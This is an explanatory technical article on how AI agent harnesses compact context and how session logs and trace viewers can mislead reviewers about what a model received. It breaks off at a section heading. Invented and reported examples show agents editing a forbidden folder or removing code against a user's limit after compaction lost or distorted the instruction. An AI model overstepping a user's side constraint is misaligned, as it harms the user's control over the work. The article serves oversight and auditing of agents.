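# Context compaction in AI agents and what their traces leave out

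## What a model reads at each call and what a trace keeps

Context compaction replaces earlier material in an AI agent's input with something shorter, so that a long task can continue within the amount of text its language model can process at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an application that accomplishes a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and executing the actions specified in the model's output. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, and one user request can lead to dozens of model calls.

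Compaction makes an agent's run harder to review afterwards. The reviewer reads a trace, the record of the run, which often still holds the entire history. Compaction may have removed some of that history from the model's input long before the agent took the action under review.

### No memory between calls

A language model keeps no record of a conversation from one call to the next. At each call, it takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces another. The continuity a user experiences comes from outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's standard interface is stateless, so a developer always sends the full conversational history. OpenAI also treats each text generation request as independent.

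Software therefore has to put the input together for every call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "harness" for all the code that runs between model calls. This code assembles the prompt, runs tools, formats their results and compacts the history.

A provider can store the earlier messages so that the developer doesn't have to resend them. OpenAI offers stored conversations and a parameter that points to the previous response. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, called message threads. The model still receives its whole input on each call, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of linked responses again as input. These features change who holds the record and for how long. OpenAI saves response objects for 30 days by default, and longer if they belong to a stored conversation. An Anthropic thread expires five minutes after its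 last request.

Because the model is stateless, its only record of earlier messages on any given call is the text that the harness or the provider supplies. Anthropic tells developers that the earlier turns in a request may include synthetic assistant messages that Claude never produced. If a summary has replaced 50 messages, the model has no separate memory of those messages to check the summary against.

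### Tokens, turns and tool calls

A model's context is the exact input it receives on one call. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in and produce on one call. Tirmazi and colleagues count only the input, but OpenAI and Anthropic also count the output, so a long answer leaves less room for the history. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text and gives a window of 1 million tokens for several current models.

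Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that everything in the request counts toward the context window: the system prompt (a standing block of instructions that the harness sends with every call), all the messages, the images and documents, and the tool definitions.

An agent acts through tools, but the model never runs them itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model produces a tool call, a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the operation and then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the operation's output, called the tool result. The loop repeats until the model gives a response without a tool call or stops for some other reason.

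Tirmazi and colleagues describe a short Codex session in which a user asks for a fix to a type error in main.py. On the first call, the model requests a shell command that prints the file. On the second, it reads the user's message, that command and the file's contents, and requests a patch to line 42. On the third, it asks to run the test suite. The test output is large enough to push the session over Codex's compaction threshold. When the harness compacts the session, it may keep or lose any of the following: the decision about the fix, the details of the failing tests and the user's original goal.

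OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025) treats a turn as a user message plus everything that follows until the next user message. By that definition, all of this happened within one turn. A reviewer should distinguish turns from calls, because an instruction from the previous turn can be many calls back.

### Why harnesses cut the context

A harness has to cut its input to fit the window, because Anthropic's API returns an error instead of an answer when the input alone exceeds it. Cost is a reason to cut much earlier, because the harness resends the history on every call. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* prices Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens at any length, so before any discount for cached text, a 900,000-token request costs $4.50 and a 9,000-token request costs 4.5 cents. Models also use long inputs less well, an effect practitioners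 call context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites reported accuracy drops of 14 to 85 percent as contexts grow, even when all the relevant information is still there. The paper also cites Anthropic's recommendation to compact at as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads, a small fraction of the window. Harnesses cut by dropping old turns, clearing old tool results, or having a model write a summary.

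### Stored history, context and view

A run with context compaction leaves behind several different texts, and much of the confusion about traces comes from treating them as one.

The stored history is the record of all turns, kept outside the model's input. Google's *Manage application history* treats storing the conversation and selecting the relevant history for each call as separate tasks for the developer. Consumer products also separate the two. When a long chat on a paid Claude plan approaches the limit, Claude summarizes the earlier messages, while the full chat history remains in storage. From then on, the input to each call differs from the saved chat.

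Deployed agents carry the compacted context forward, and each new compaction works on the output of the last, because writing a fresh summary from the stored history for every user query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate the cost for a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. At the prices of Claude Fable 5, each 100,000-token summary would cost $8 for the input and $5 for the output, and would take about 26 minutes to generate. An instruction that drops out of the compacted context may remain in storage, but it has no effect on the model unless the user repeats it, the agent happens to reread a file that contains it, or the harness reloads old turns, which Shah and Kathrotia call page back.

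The context of call t is what the model received on that call. The harness's logged copy of the request is very good evidence of the context, but the two can differ slightly. On older Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic's API strips the model's reasoning from previous turns when a developer passes it back. On some other models, the API inserts a running count of the remaining tokens.

The view is what a trace viewer shows on the reviewer's screen. The viewer builds it from a session log or from spans, which are timed records of single operations such as a model call or a tool run. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) finds that the available tools are extensive at collecting and transporting such records, but that they aggregate spans and maintain no model of what a run is doing. A viewer of this kind can list 75 calls in order without showing which earlier entries were in the input to the 75th.

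The stored history sometimes contains enough to work out what the model read at a given call. Snowflake's *Use threads with the Cortex Agent REST API* describes a stored thread that holds both the conversation messages and the compaction summaries, numbered in one sequence. To recover what the model read, a developer fetches the newest summary and every conversation message with a higher number. Reading only the conversation messages gives a longer text.

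### When a trace misleads

Let C(t) be the set of items in the context of call t, and R(t) the set of items that a reader of the view would take to be there. The gap at call t is the set of items in R(t) that are not in C(t). A trace misleads about call t when this gap is not empty.

An item here is a piece of content, such as an instruction, a fact or a test result, however it is worded. If a summary restates a rule faithfully, the rule is still in the context even though the user's original sentence is gone.

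By this definition, a trace can mislead even when every entry is genuine, complete and in the right order. The gap also depends partly on how the trace is displayed. Suppose a trace viewer draws a line at the compaction boundary, the point at which the harness replaced the earlier context, and shows the summary that took its place. A reader would then stop assuming that everything above the line was available to the model below it, so R(t) would shrink even though the history and the context had not changed.

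In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to refactor some code and adds "do not touch the billing folder". This is a side constraint, an instruction about how a task may be done that stays in force over later turns. The agent follows it for 60 calls, by which point the context holds 160,000 tokens. The harness then replaces the context with the 4,000-token system prompt and a 6,000-token summary. The summary covers the files changed so far, the failing tests and the next steps, but omits the rule about the billing folder. The following calls add another 25,000 tokens, and at call 75 the agent edits a file in that folder.

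| Point in the run | Tokens in the context | Tokens of history in the view | Rule in the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 60 | 160,000 | 160,000 | Yes |
| Just after the replacement | 10,000 | 160,000 | No |
| Call 75 | 35,000 | 185,000 | No |

At call 75, the model received 35,000 tokens, made up of the system prompt, a 6,000-token summary, and the 25,000 tokens that arrived after the replacement. A reviewer who opens the trace sees about 185,000 tokens of history, with the user's rule near the top and the forbidden edit near the bottom, and may not see the summary at all. The model did not receive 156,000 of those tokens, including the rule, but the reviewer would naturally conclude that the agent had the rule and disregarded it.

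The user's rule was lost because it was in a part of the context that the harness rewrites, not because of its wording or its importance to the user. If it had been in the system prompt, the harness would have sent it with every call, including those after the replacement.

### Absent, or present and unused

Suppose the agent in the example had edited the billing folder at call 50. The view would look much the same, with a rule at the top and a violation further down, but the rule would still have been in the context when the model failed to follow it. The context-rot results that Chen and colleagues cite make this a realistic possibility, since accuracy fell in those tests even though nothing was missing from the input. Evidence that an instruction was in the context therefore does not show that it influenced the output.

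In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that search code repositories. She separates failures of availability, retrieval and placement from failures of use, and treats whether the context was sufficient for the task as a separate question. In the billing example, the rule was available in storage throughout. At call 50 it was in the context but the model did not use it, and at call 75 it had not been placed in the context.

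The distinction matters because the two failures need different fixes. A better summary, or a harness that adds the user's rules back after each compaction, would have helped at call 75. Neither would have helped at call 50, when the user's own words were still in the context. A file permission that blocks writes to the folder would have prevented both edits, and it doesn't depend on what the model reads.

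Some cases fall in between, because a summary can also alter an instruction. Chen and colleagues describe one from a real coding trace. The task was to remove the calls to a function from one file, a.py, and keep them in another, b.py. The agent had finished with a.py when compaction took place, and the summary gave the task as removing the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the code broke. The summary had replaced the user's limit on the task with a contrary instruction, so the agent was following its input when it did what the user had ruled out.

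## How harnesses drop, clear and summarize earlier turns

The summary in the a.py case rewrote the user's instruction. A harness that only clears old tool results would have left the instruction unchanged, and one that drops the oldest turns might have removed it. The kind of compaction determines what a run can lose and whether the agent can get it back.

### When a harness compacts

Most harnesses compact once the history fills a set fraction of the context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual fraction at 90 to 95 percent. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) gives a lower range, often 70 to 90 percent. Docker's agent software and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating models, both compact at 90 percent by default (Docker, *Managing Context & Compaction*; UK AISI, *Compaction*).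 At that setting, a harness with a 200,000-token window compacts when the history reaches 180,000 tokens.

Developers can also set the trigger as a fixed number of tokens, which amounts to a different α for each model. Salle and colleagues ran several models at the same thresholds, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Those thresholds were 40 to 95 percent of the context window for GPT-5.3-Codex but 16 to 38 percent for the models that accept about a million tokens.

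The rule only works if the harness has accurate values for both h and W. When Inspect can't determine a model's window, it prints a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens. At the default α it would then compact at 115,200 tokens, even if the model could take a million. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an error in h. Anthropic's software development kit (SDK), which runs inside the developer's program, adds up the token counts that the API reports after each response. When the model uses a web search that runs on Anthropic's servers, those counts include repeated reads from several internal calls. In Anthropic's example, the conversation may be only 63,000 tokens long, but the SDK counts 334,400 and compacts too early.

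Harnesses usually check the size of the context between steps of the agent's work. OpenCode, the open-source coding harness that Salle and colleagues used, compares the token count with the compaction threshold after every assistant turn. Compaction can therefore happen between a failed test and its fix, or halfway through a series of edits. Users can also start compaction manually, and Docker has a command for this that works even when automatic compaction is off.

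### Dropping the oldest turns

Truncation is the simplest kind of compaction. OpenAI published a version in 2025 that keeps the last N user turns. The code counts user messages backward from the end of the history, keeps everything from the Nth one onward and deletes the rest.

OpenAI's example has eight items. A user says hello, the assistant replies, the assistant calls a lookup tool and the tool returns a result. The user then says "it didn't work", the assistant suggests a reboot, the user reports error 42 and the assistant answers. With N set to 2, the code keeps the last four items and drops the first four, including the lookup and its result. Nothing replaces them, so the model has no sign that the lookup happened.

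Cutting only at user messages keeps each turn whole, but it removes little when an agent works alone for hours. If the run contains a single user message, the whole run is one turn and the code keeps all of it. OpenAI notes that a recent turn with very large tool results can still overflow the window.

Inspect's trim strategy cuts by message count instead. By default, it keeps 80 percent of the conversation messages, along with all system messages and the input messages that set the task. With 200 conversation messages, it would drop the oldest 40, and it drops more each time it runs. The number of tokens this frees depends on whether the dropped messages were short replies or contained long files.

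Some software marks where it has cut messages. TanStack's *Compaction* describes a library that drops the oldest messages by default and puts a short marker in their place. The model can't read the dropped messages, but it can tell that the conversation began earlier.

Harnesses differ in whether they keep the dropped turns elsewhere. OpenAI's example code trims the session's storage every time it adds a message, so the older turns are deleted there too. Inspect changes only the model's input and keeps the full history. In either case, the agent can't read the dropped turns unless the developer gives it a tool to do so.

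Semenov and Dorofeev object that truncation removes messages regardless of their purpose. It may remove the tool call that defined a variable the agent is still using. It may also remove instructions that still apply. In the billing example, a harness that truncates would eventually drop the user's rule because it came near the start, unless the harness protects the task's opening messages, as Inspect does.

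### Clearing old tool results

A coding agent's history consists largely of files, search results and test output. Clearing removes this material and keeps the conversation around it. Salle and colleagues describe how OpenCode does it, under the name of pruning. The procedure runs after every assistant turn and doesn't call a model:

1. Leave the last exchange between user and assistant as it is.
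2. Go backward through the history and keep tool outputs until they fill a budget of 40,000 tokens.
3. Add up the tool outputs older than that. If clearing them would free fewer than 20,000 tokens, change nothing.
4. Otherwise, replace each of the older outputs with "[Old tool result content cleared]". The tool's name and arguments stay.

Suppose that, before the last exchange, an agent has received five tool outputs of 15,000, 12,000, 20,000, 14,000 and 6,000 tokens, from oldest to newest. The three newest add up to exactly 40,000 tokens, so the harness keeps them. The two oldest add up to 27,000, which is above the minimum, so the harness clears both. If the oldest had been only 5,000 tokens, clearing both would have freed only 17,000, so the harness would have kept all five outputs.

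Other software applies the same idea but counts tool calls instead of using a token budget. LangChain's *ClearToolUsesEdit* has the same default trigger as Anthropic's API and keeps the same number of results, but it runs in the developer's program.

| Software | Default trigger | Tool results it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, as Salle and colleagues describe it | Checks after every assistant turn and clears if this frees at least 20,000 tokens | The most recent 40,000 tokens |
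| Anthropic's API | 100,000 input tokens | The last 3 |
| LangChain | 100,000 tokens | The last 3 |
| Inspect's edit strategy | 90 percent of the window | The last 3 |

A minimum such as OpenCode's 20,000 tokens makes sense because clearing can also cost money. Providers cache the beginning of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt starts the same way. Clearing an early tool result changes the prompt from that point on, so the provider has to process the rest again. Anthropic therefore lets developers set the smallest number of tokens worth clearing, and clears nothing if it can't free that many. Semenov and Dorofeev warn that removing a little at almost every turn may mean paying repeatedly to fill a cache that is never used. A summary at least keeps the beginning of the prompt stable until the next compaction.

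After old tool results are cleared, the model can still see that it opened a certain file or ran a certain test, and it can make the same call again. If the file hasn't changed, this restores exactly what was lost. A test log from before a fix is harder to recover, because rerunning the test shows how the code behaves now. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing in both Inspect and Anthropic's API, and can also choose to clear the arguments of old calls, which leaves the model with less information for repeating them.

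Clearing doesn't remove the user's messages, so the rule about the billing folder would have survived if the user typed it into the conversation. If the agent had instead read the rule in a file of project guidelines, the rule would have been part of a tool result, and the harness could have cleared it.

### Removing earlier reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. The API returns this reasoning in separate blocks, which the harness can send back with the next call. One strategy that Salle and colleagues tested removes reasoning older than the last ten assistant turns when the context overflows, and then has a model summarize the rest. The summarizer receives a record of what the agent did without the older explanations of why.

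Anthropic has a separate setting for removing reasoning. When enabled, it keeps only the reasoning from the latest assistant turn by default. Tool results don't start a new turn, so an agent can make many calls in a row and keep all its reasoning for the current request. The setting removes earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. If developers leave the setting out, the amount of reasoning kept depends on the model, and some models keep all of it.

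Reasoning can also disappear as a side effect of editing earlier turns. On Anthropic's newest models, a harness that edits its own copy of the history can invalidate the reasoning blocks in every assistant turn after the edited one. Edits that Anthropic makes on its own servers don't have this effect.

Inspect's edit strategy first clears reasoning from all but the most recent assistant turn, then removes the results of all but the last three tool calls. It clears more material each time the context fills up again. By default, the tool calls themselves remain visible.

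Semenov and Dorofeev propose a longer sequence. Their agent marks off its work in episodes, labels each one as exploration or action, and declares which explorations an action relied on. When the context exceeds its budget, the harness picks the oldest finished action episode, since the effects of an edit are already on disk. It turns to exploration episodes only when it has no action episodes left to remove, and never removes an exploration while an action that relied on it is still in the context. Within an episode it takes out the least valuable material first and stops as soon as the context fits:

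1. The reasoning, in exploration episodes.
2. Bulky outputs such as search results and directory listings.
3. Smaller tool interactions such as file reads and commands.
4. The episode as a whole.

The harness never removes anything the user wrote. If it can't meet the budget otherwise, it reports the problem. But the scheme depends on the agent's labels, so an agent that mislabels an exploration as an action will lose the material too soon.

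Both sequences remove reasoning first, on the view that it matters least once the agent has acted. Semenov and Dorofeev argue that its conclusions show up in the later tool calls and decisions. That holds for the option the agent chose, but a tool call seldom records the options the agent rejected. The agent can open a file again to recover a cleared tool result, but it can't recover old reasoning unless something has saved it, and new reasoning about the same question may differ.

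### Replacing the history with a summary

Summarization is the default in most coding harnesses, according to Salle and colleagues. OpenCode adds a message asking the model to summarize the conversation, then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The new context leaves out the user's original messages, so an instruction from the first message stays in the context only if the summary restates it.

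Other harnesses keep more of the original wording. Inspect's summary strategy keeps the system and input messages and summarizes only the conversation that followed, so an instruction that a user adds halfway through would be replaced too. OpenAI's 2025 example keeps the last N turns word for word and replaces everything older with two invented messages. The first is written as a user's request for a summary of the conversation so far, and the second gives the summary as the assistant's reply.

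Anthropic illustrates the reduction in size with an agent that analyzes a directory of files. Compaction replaces a history of more than 50 exchanges and nearly 100,000 tokens with a single message of about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. This summary gives the number of files analyzed (52), a few findings, the next steps and the user's preference for Markdown. The contents of the files are no longer in the history, but the agent can open the files again.

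If a tool call has not returned a result when the SDK compacts the conversation, the SDK removes the call before Claude writes the summary. Claude then has to make the call again if it still needs the result.

What the summary contains depends partly on the summarizer's instructions, which differ even within one company. The default prompt in Anthropic's SDK calls for the user's constraints, the reasons for decisions, failed approaches and any promises made to the user. The default for summaries on Anthropic's servers, as Anthropic's *Compaction* gave it in May 2026, is much shorter. It calls for anything helpful, such as the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned, and doesn't mention constraints. A developer's own prompt replaces this default completely. OpenCode's prompt calls for constraints that should persist, but Salle and colleagues found that models often left them out.

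The model that writes the summary can be different from the one doing the task. Inspect and Anthropic's SDK both let developers choose a separate model to write it. Salle and colleagues found that using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, to summarize for larger ones lowered the scores of some agents but not others.

Before these tests, researchers had questioned whether summaries were worth their cost. Salle and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Lindenbauer and colleagues, who used the SWE-agent harness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. One version of the agent summarized its history with a language model. The other used observation masking, in which the harness replaced each tool output with a placeholder after a set number of turns. The masking version solved about as many problems at lower cost.

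The result is a good reason to clear tool results before resorting to a summary, but it has little bearing on lost instructions. Salle and colleagues point out that the runs were much shorter than theirs and that both versions kept the original task prompt in context, so neither could lose the rules of the task. OpenCode's pruning also differs from pure masking because the harness still writes a summary when the context fills up.

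### Saving the old context to a file

A harness can save the history before summarizing it. In the version Salle and colleagues tested, the harness writes the system prompt, all user and assistant messages, and every tool call with its output to a JSON file. The summary includes the file's location so the agent can find it.

This makes every lost item recoverable in principle, but the agent will only look if it realizes something is missing. If the summary omits the rule about the billing folder, the agent has no particular reason to search for one. Reading the whole file would put almost all of the old context back into the window, so the agent needs to search for specific passages.

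With memory tools, the model chooses what to keep. When the context approaches the threshold, Inspect warns the model to save important information, such as decisions, discoveries and file paths, to a directory of memory files. After compaction, Inspect replaces the saved content in the messages with a note of what the model saved. Anthropic gives a similar warning when developers combine its memory tool with clearing. The agent can read the memory files later, but they contain only what the model chose to save at the time.

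### Compaction on the provider's servers

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer to do the compacting themselves. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two versions, both in beta. With compaction on demand, the developer's program requests a summary and receives it in a compaction block. The program then puts the block at the start of the message list, replacing the messages it covers, and can keep the latest turns word for word after it. It can also let the agent continue while Claude writes the summary, in which case the summary enters the context some time after the request.

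In the other version, the developer sets a threshold and the API handles compaction. In May 2026, Anthropic gave the default threshold as 150,000 input tokens and the minimum as 50,000. When the input exceeds the threshold, Claude writes a summary, the API places it in a compaction block, and Claude continues the same response from the shorter context. The developer's program appends this response to the message list as usual. On later requests, the API ignores everything before the block. Developers who want to keep recent messages or add instructions can have the API pause after the summary.

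The developer's program may keep sending the full history. This is also true when Anthropic clears tool results, because the clearing happens on the server and the program keeps an unmodified copy. With these features on, a log of outgoing requests can therefore include text the model never received, which may be most of the conversation.

OpenAI also compacts automatically once the context crosses a threshold the developer sets. The server adds a compaction item to the response it is streaming, prunes the context and lets the model continue. The first part of a response can therefore be based on the full history and the rest on the compacted version. Developers can also trigger compaction themselves, or send the whole context to a separate endpoint that returns a shorter one. The shorter context generally includes some of the original items as well as the compaction item.

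OpenAI encrypts the compaction item and does not intend people to interpret it. A developer can read one of Anthropic's summaries to check whether it mentions the billing folder, but can't do this with OpenAI's item. Inspect's recommended setting uses the provider's own compaction if there is one, and otherwise has a model write a summary. It can therefore produce a readable summary for one model and an encrypted item for another.

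What survives can also depend on whether compaction is automatic or manual. If a developer adds a tool mid-conversation, OpenAI's automatic compaction preserves the tool's definition inside the encrypted item. Manual compaction doesn't preserve the definition, so the developer has to supply it again.

### Repeated compaction

A long run may pass the threshold many times. The first summary, S₁, covers the original history, and each later summary, Sₙ, covers only the previous summary, Sₙ₋₁, and Hₙ, the material added since then. An instruction missing from Sₙ₋₁ can return only if the user repeats it or the agent reads it again during Hₙ.

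Losses therefore accumulate. If each summary had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping a given instruction, the instruction would survive ten compactions only 35 percent of the time. Real summaries aren't independent, since each builds on the wording of the last, but Salle and colleagues found that more of a task's rules were missing after more compactions. Clearing and truncation are also permanent for the model, because each new pass starts from a context that no longer contains the removed material.

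The threshold has a large effect on how often this happens. Suppose that a run adds 1 million tokens in total and each compaction reduces the context to 10,000. With a threshold of 160,000, the harness compacts six times, and with a threshold of 380,000 it compacts twice. Salle and colleagues measured the following averages per run across their three benchmarks:

| Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
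|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 tokens | 4.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 |
| 260,000 tokens | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 380,000 tokens | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The averages are rough. For GPT-5.3-Codex at the lowest threshold, the 95 percent confidence interval is plus or minus 17 compactions, because a few very long runs dominate the mean on one of the benchmarks. In the runs with the most compactions, the agent spent most of its time repeating the same tests and rereading files. The number of compactions also depends on how an agent uses its tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview compacted about once per run at the lowest threshold, partly because it took fewer steps and its tool outputs were short, with a median of 26 characters compared with 918 for Claude Opus 4.6.

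### How often real coding sessions compact

Salle and colleagues chose benchmarks long enough to trigger compaction. The University of Washington's TraceLab project has published a collection of coding sessions from ordinary use, and SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* counts the compactions in 8,058 of them, 5,319 with Claude and 2,739 with Codex.

TraceLab infers compactions from the length of the input at each model call. It counts a drop as a compaction if it meets three conditions:

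- The input shrinks by at least 64,000 tokens.
- Before the drop, the input was at least 75 percent of the largest input in that session.
- The input doesn't return to 75 percent of its earlier size within the next three calls.

The last condition excludes brief dips, which TraceLab attributes to branches and edits in the conversation.

By this measure, 8.8 percent of the sessions compacted at least once (4.4 percent for Claude and 17.4 percent for Codex). Sessions that compacted did so 3.5 times on average, and the top 1 percent of Codex sessions that compacted did so at least 37 times. The gap between Claude and Codex could reflect different context windows, compaction thresholds or tasks, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

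About 79 percent of the compactions came directly after a tool result, in the middle of the agent's work. The rest followed a user's message, which could be a command to compact or a new request that pushed the context over the limit. In most cases, the user had not just done anything to trigger the compaction and had no particular reason to repeat earlier instructions.

These figures leave out cuts below the 64,000-token minimum, such as the 27,000 tokens of tool results cleared in the OpenCode example. They may also omit a compaction if the agent rereads many large files immediately afterward, because its context may refill fast enough to fail the third condition. The share of sessions in which the model lost some earlier material is therefore probably higher than 8.8 percent.

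## What session logs and tracing tools record about compaction

TraceLab's method of looking for drops in input length works on any log with a token count for each model call. A drop shows roughly when the harness cut the context, but not what it removed. Some logs contain far more than token counts, and others contain no sign of the cut. Five patterns are in use:

| What the log contains | Example | What a reviewer can recover |
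|---|---|---|
| Every request to the model, word for word | Claude Code with request logging turned on | The input to each call, and the cut if the reviewer compares two calls |
| The old turns, a boundary and the summary | Claude Code's session files | Most of the input to each call |
| Summaries, but not the temporary trimming of tool results | OpenClaw in May 2026 | The summaries, but not which tool results the harness had trimmed |
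| A boundary with encrypted contents | Codex with OpenAI's models | The messages that stayed word for word, but not the rest |
| The full message history | The history that Inspect's agents keep | Nothing about the cut |

A program can move from one pattern to another when its settings or its model provider change.

### Logging every request

Claude Code can record each request it sends and each response it receives if a developer turns on OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES, which is off by default. The developer can put the text in log events, where Claude Code truncates it at 60 KB by default, or write it to files in full. At about four characters per token, 60 KB is around 15,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the context at call 60 in the billing example, so a reviewer needs the full files.

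Each request in these logs normally repeats the previous message list and adds new material at the end. Compaction breaks this pattern, so if the old list isn't the beginning of the new one, the harness has changed something. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation of a tool that imports Claude Code's records into a monitoring system, describes a test of this pattern on 15 requests from a six-turn session. Earlier messages were unchanged except for a cache marker, which moved to the newest message each time. When the marker moved, some of the messages it left also changed format from a block to a plain string. A byte-for-byte comparison would report these changes as edits, so a reviewer should compare only the text.

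SkyWalking's session included a manual compaction, which involved three requests:

- The last ordinary request contained the full history.
- The request for a summary copied that history up to the latest prompt and added an instruction to summarize it.
- The next ordinary request began a new message list with the summary.

In the billing example, a reviewer could search all three for the user's rule. If the rule is in the first two but not the third, the summarizer received it and left it out.

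These logs take up a lot of space. The 15 requests and their responses came to 1.74 MB, compared with 0.68 MB for the session files from the same work. The difference grows as the run gets longer, because every request repeats the history. If the context in the billing example grew evenly to 160,000 tokens over 60 calls, the logged requests would add up to about 4.9 million tokens. Most of that would be repetition, and SkyWalking's adapter stored its test session in 22 percent of the original space.

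A logged request also differs from the context the model receives if the provider clears or compacts it on arrival. The reviewer then has to read the responses too, because Anthropic's compaction block first appears in a response.

### Claude Code's session files

By default, Claude Code saves each session as a file with one JSON record per line. Most records have an identifier, uuid, and a parentUuid field that points to the record they follow. After a compaction, Claude Code adds two records that matter to a reviewer.

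The first is the compaction boundary, which has type "system" and subtype "compact_boundary". Its parentUuid is empty, so it starts a new chain, but its logicalParentUuid points to the last message before the compaction. The boundary also records whether the compaction was manual or automatic and, in preTokens, the size of the context beforehand.

The second record contains the summary. Its type is "user", as if a person had typed it, but its isCompactSummary field is set to true. Its parentUuid points to the boundary.

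Programs that receive the boundary through a software library may get less or more information than this. ClaudeCode, an Elixir library, documents only the trigger and the token count before compaction. ClaudeAgentSDK, a Ruby library, also lists the token count afterward, a preserved segment and any custom instructions. A reviewer can tell from the two counts how much the context shrank, but needs the summary to find out whether a particular instruction survived.

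#### Whether the earlier lines stay in the file

A blog post about the file format, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote at a developer's request, appears to give conflicting accounts of what happens to the old messages. It says Claude Code "discards the original messages" and erases the identifier that logicalParentUuid refers to. But it also tells readers to find the real messages above the boundary, which would be impossible if Claude Code had deleted them.

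When Claude Code compacts a session, it removes earlier messages from the model's input but keeps them in the session file. In *What Actually Happens When You Run `/compact` in Claude Code*, anton copied a session file before and after a manual compaction and intercepted the requests with a proxy. The file grew from 24 lines to 27, while the request shrank from 21 messages to 3. SkyWalking examined 60 main session files and 2,851 files from subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) and never observed Claude Code shortening any of them.

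In anton's capture, the messages in the request after compaction had about an eighth as many tokens as those in the request before it, by an approximate count with OpenAI's tokenizer. This does not support his suggestion, in a comment under his post, that Claude switches between the summary and the exact conversation as needed.

Claude Code later deletes whole session files. On SkyWalking's test machine, 330 of the 345 sessions listed in the prompt history no longer had a session file. Some sessions had lost the main file but still had their subagents' files, so someone reviewing a session later might find a subagent's actions without the user's original instructions.

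#### Reconstructing the context at a chosen call

SkyWalking's measurements cover Claude Code versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.251 on one machine. For files in that format, a reviewer can work out most of what the model received on a given call:

1. Open the file of the agent that made the call. SkyWalking found no compactions in subagents' files, so a subagent's context goes back to the start of its file.
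2. Remove duplicate records, keeping the first copy of each uuid. Claude Code sometimes writes a block of copies just before a boundary, and these can lack tool output that the originals contain.
3. Find the first line of the call's response. A response often takes up several lines, which share a message identifier.
4. Go up the file to the nearest record with the subtype "compact_boundary". If there isn't one, start from the top of the file.
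5. Take the summary on the line below the boundary, and check that its parentUuid matches the boundary's uuid.
6. Add the messages and attachments between the summary and the call, in the order of the lines. Leave out any branch that the user abandoned by going back to an earlier point.
7. Check whether the boundary lists preserved messages. The name suggests that Claude Code carried them over word for word, so a reviewer shouldn't declare an instruction lost if it is in one of them.
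8. Compare the length of the result with the token counts saved with the response, adding up new input, cache reads and cache writes.

The order of the lines matters because sorting by time or following parentUuid can rebuild a call incorrectly. In all 26 compactions that SkyWalking checked, the summary's timestamp was slightly earlier than the boundary's, so sorting by time puts the summary among the old turns. Following parentUuid backward from the call misses material whenever the agent used several tools at once, because the chain forks and this method follows only one branch. In SkyWalking's first set of files, 39 percent of the calls rebuilt this way contained a tool request without its result, so Anthropic's API would have rejected them.

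Applied to the billing example, with invented line numbers, the procedure gives this:

| Lines | Record | Relevant fields | In the context of call 75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request and the rule | uuid: u1 | No |
| 2–190 | Calls 1 to 60, with their tool results | Last message: a60 | No |
| 191 | Compaction boundary | uuid: b1; parentUuid: empty; logicalParentUuid: a60; preTokens: 160,000 | Marks where the context starts |
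| 192 | Summary | parentUuid: b1; isCompactSummary: true | Yes |
| 193–234 | Calls 61 to 74, with their tool results | | Yes |
| 235 | Call 75, which edits the billing folder | | This is the model's response |

The reviewer starts at line 235, goes up to the boundary at line 191 and collects lines 192 to 234. The rule on line 1 is outside that range, and the summary on line 192 doesn't mention it. Following logicalParentUuid from the boundary to a60 would let someone read the conversation from the beginning, but it would also bring back 190 lines that the model didn't have.

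#### What the reconstruction can miss

In SkyWalking's main set of files, a third of the messages that people typed appeared only as attachments. Users sent these while the agent was still working, and Claude Code saved them as queued commands. A reader who collects only ordinary user messages would miss them, and a late instruction such as "leave the billing folder alone" is likely to be among them.

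The files from these versions also lack the system prompt and the tool definitions. Later files, from versions 2.1.259 to 2.1.286 of the VS Code extension, contain snapshots of the system prompt, and about half of the snapshots include tool definitions. Claude Code adds a block containing the project's instruction file, the user's email address and the date to the first user message. The session file doesn't contain this block in the form the model received, though SkyWalking could recover 89 to 99 percent of the underlying text from attachments. A rule in the project's instruction file could therefore reach the model without appearing in any message in the session file.

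The order of some inserted text depends on beta settings that the session file doesn't record. SkyWalking concludes that a session file isn't enough to reconstruct the exact request. This hardly matters for most questions about a user's instruction, because they depend on whether the instruction is anywhere in the input.

Older sessions may be spread over several files. Claude's post describes 825 session files, 62 of which continued an earlier session and began with records copied from it. SkyWalking found that the versions it examined keep writing to the same file when a user resumes a session. A reviewer reading an older file should check whether its first records carry a different session's identifier, because the user's original request may be in that session's file.

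### OpenClaw's temporary trimming

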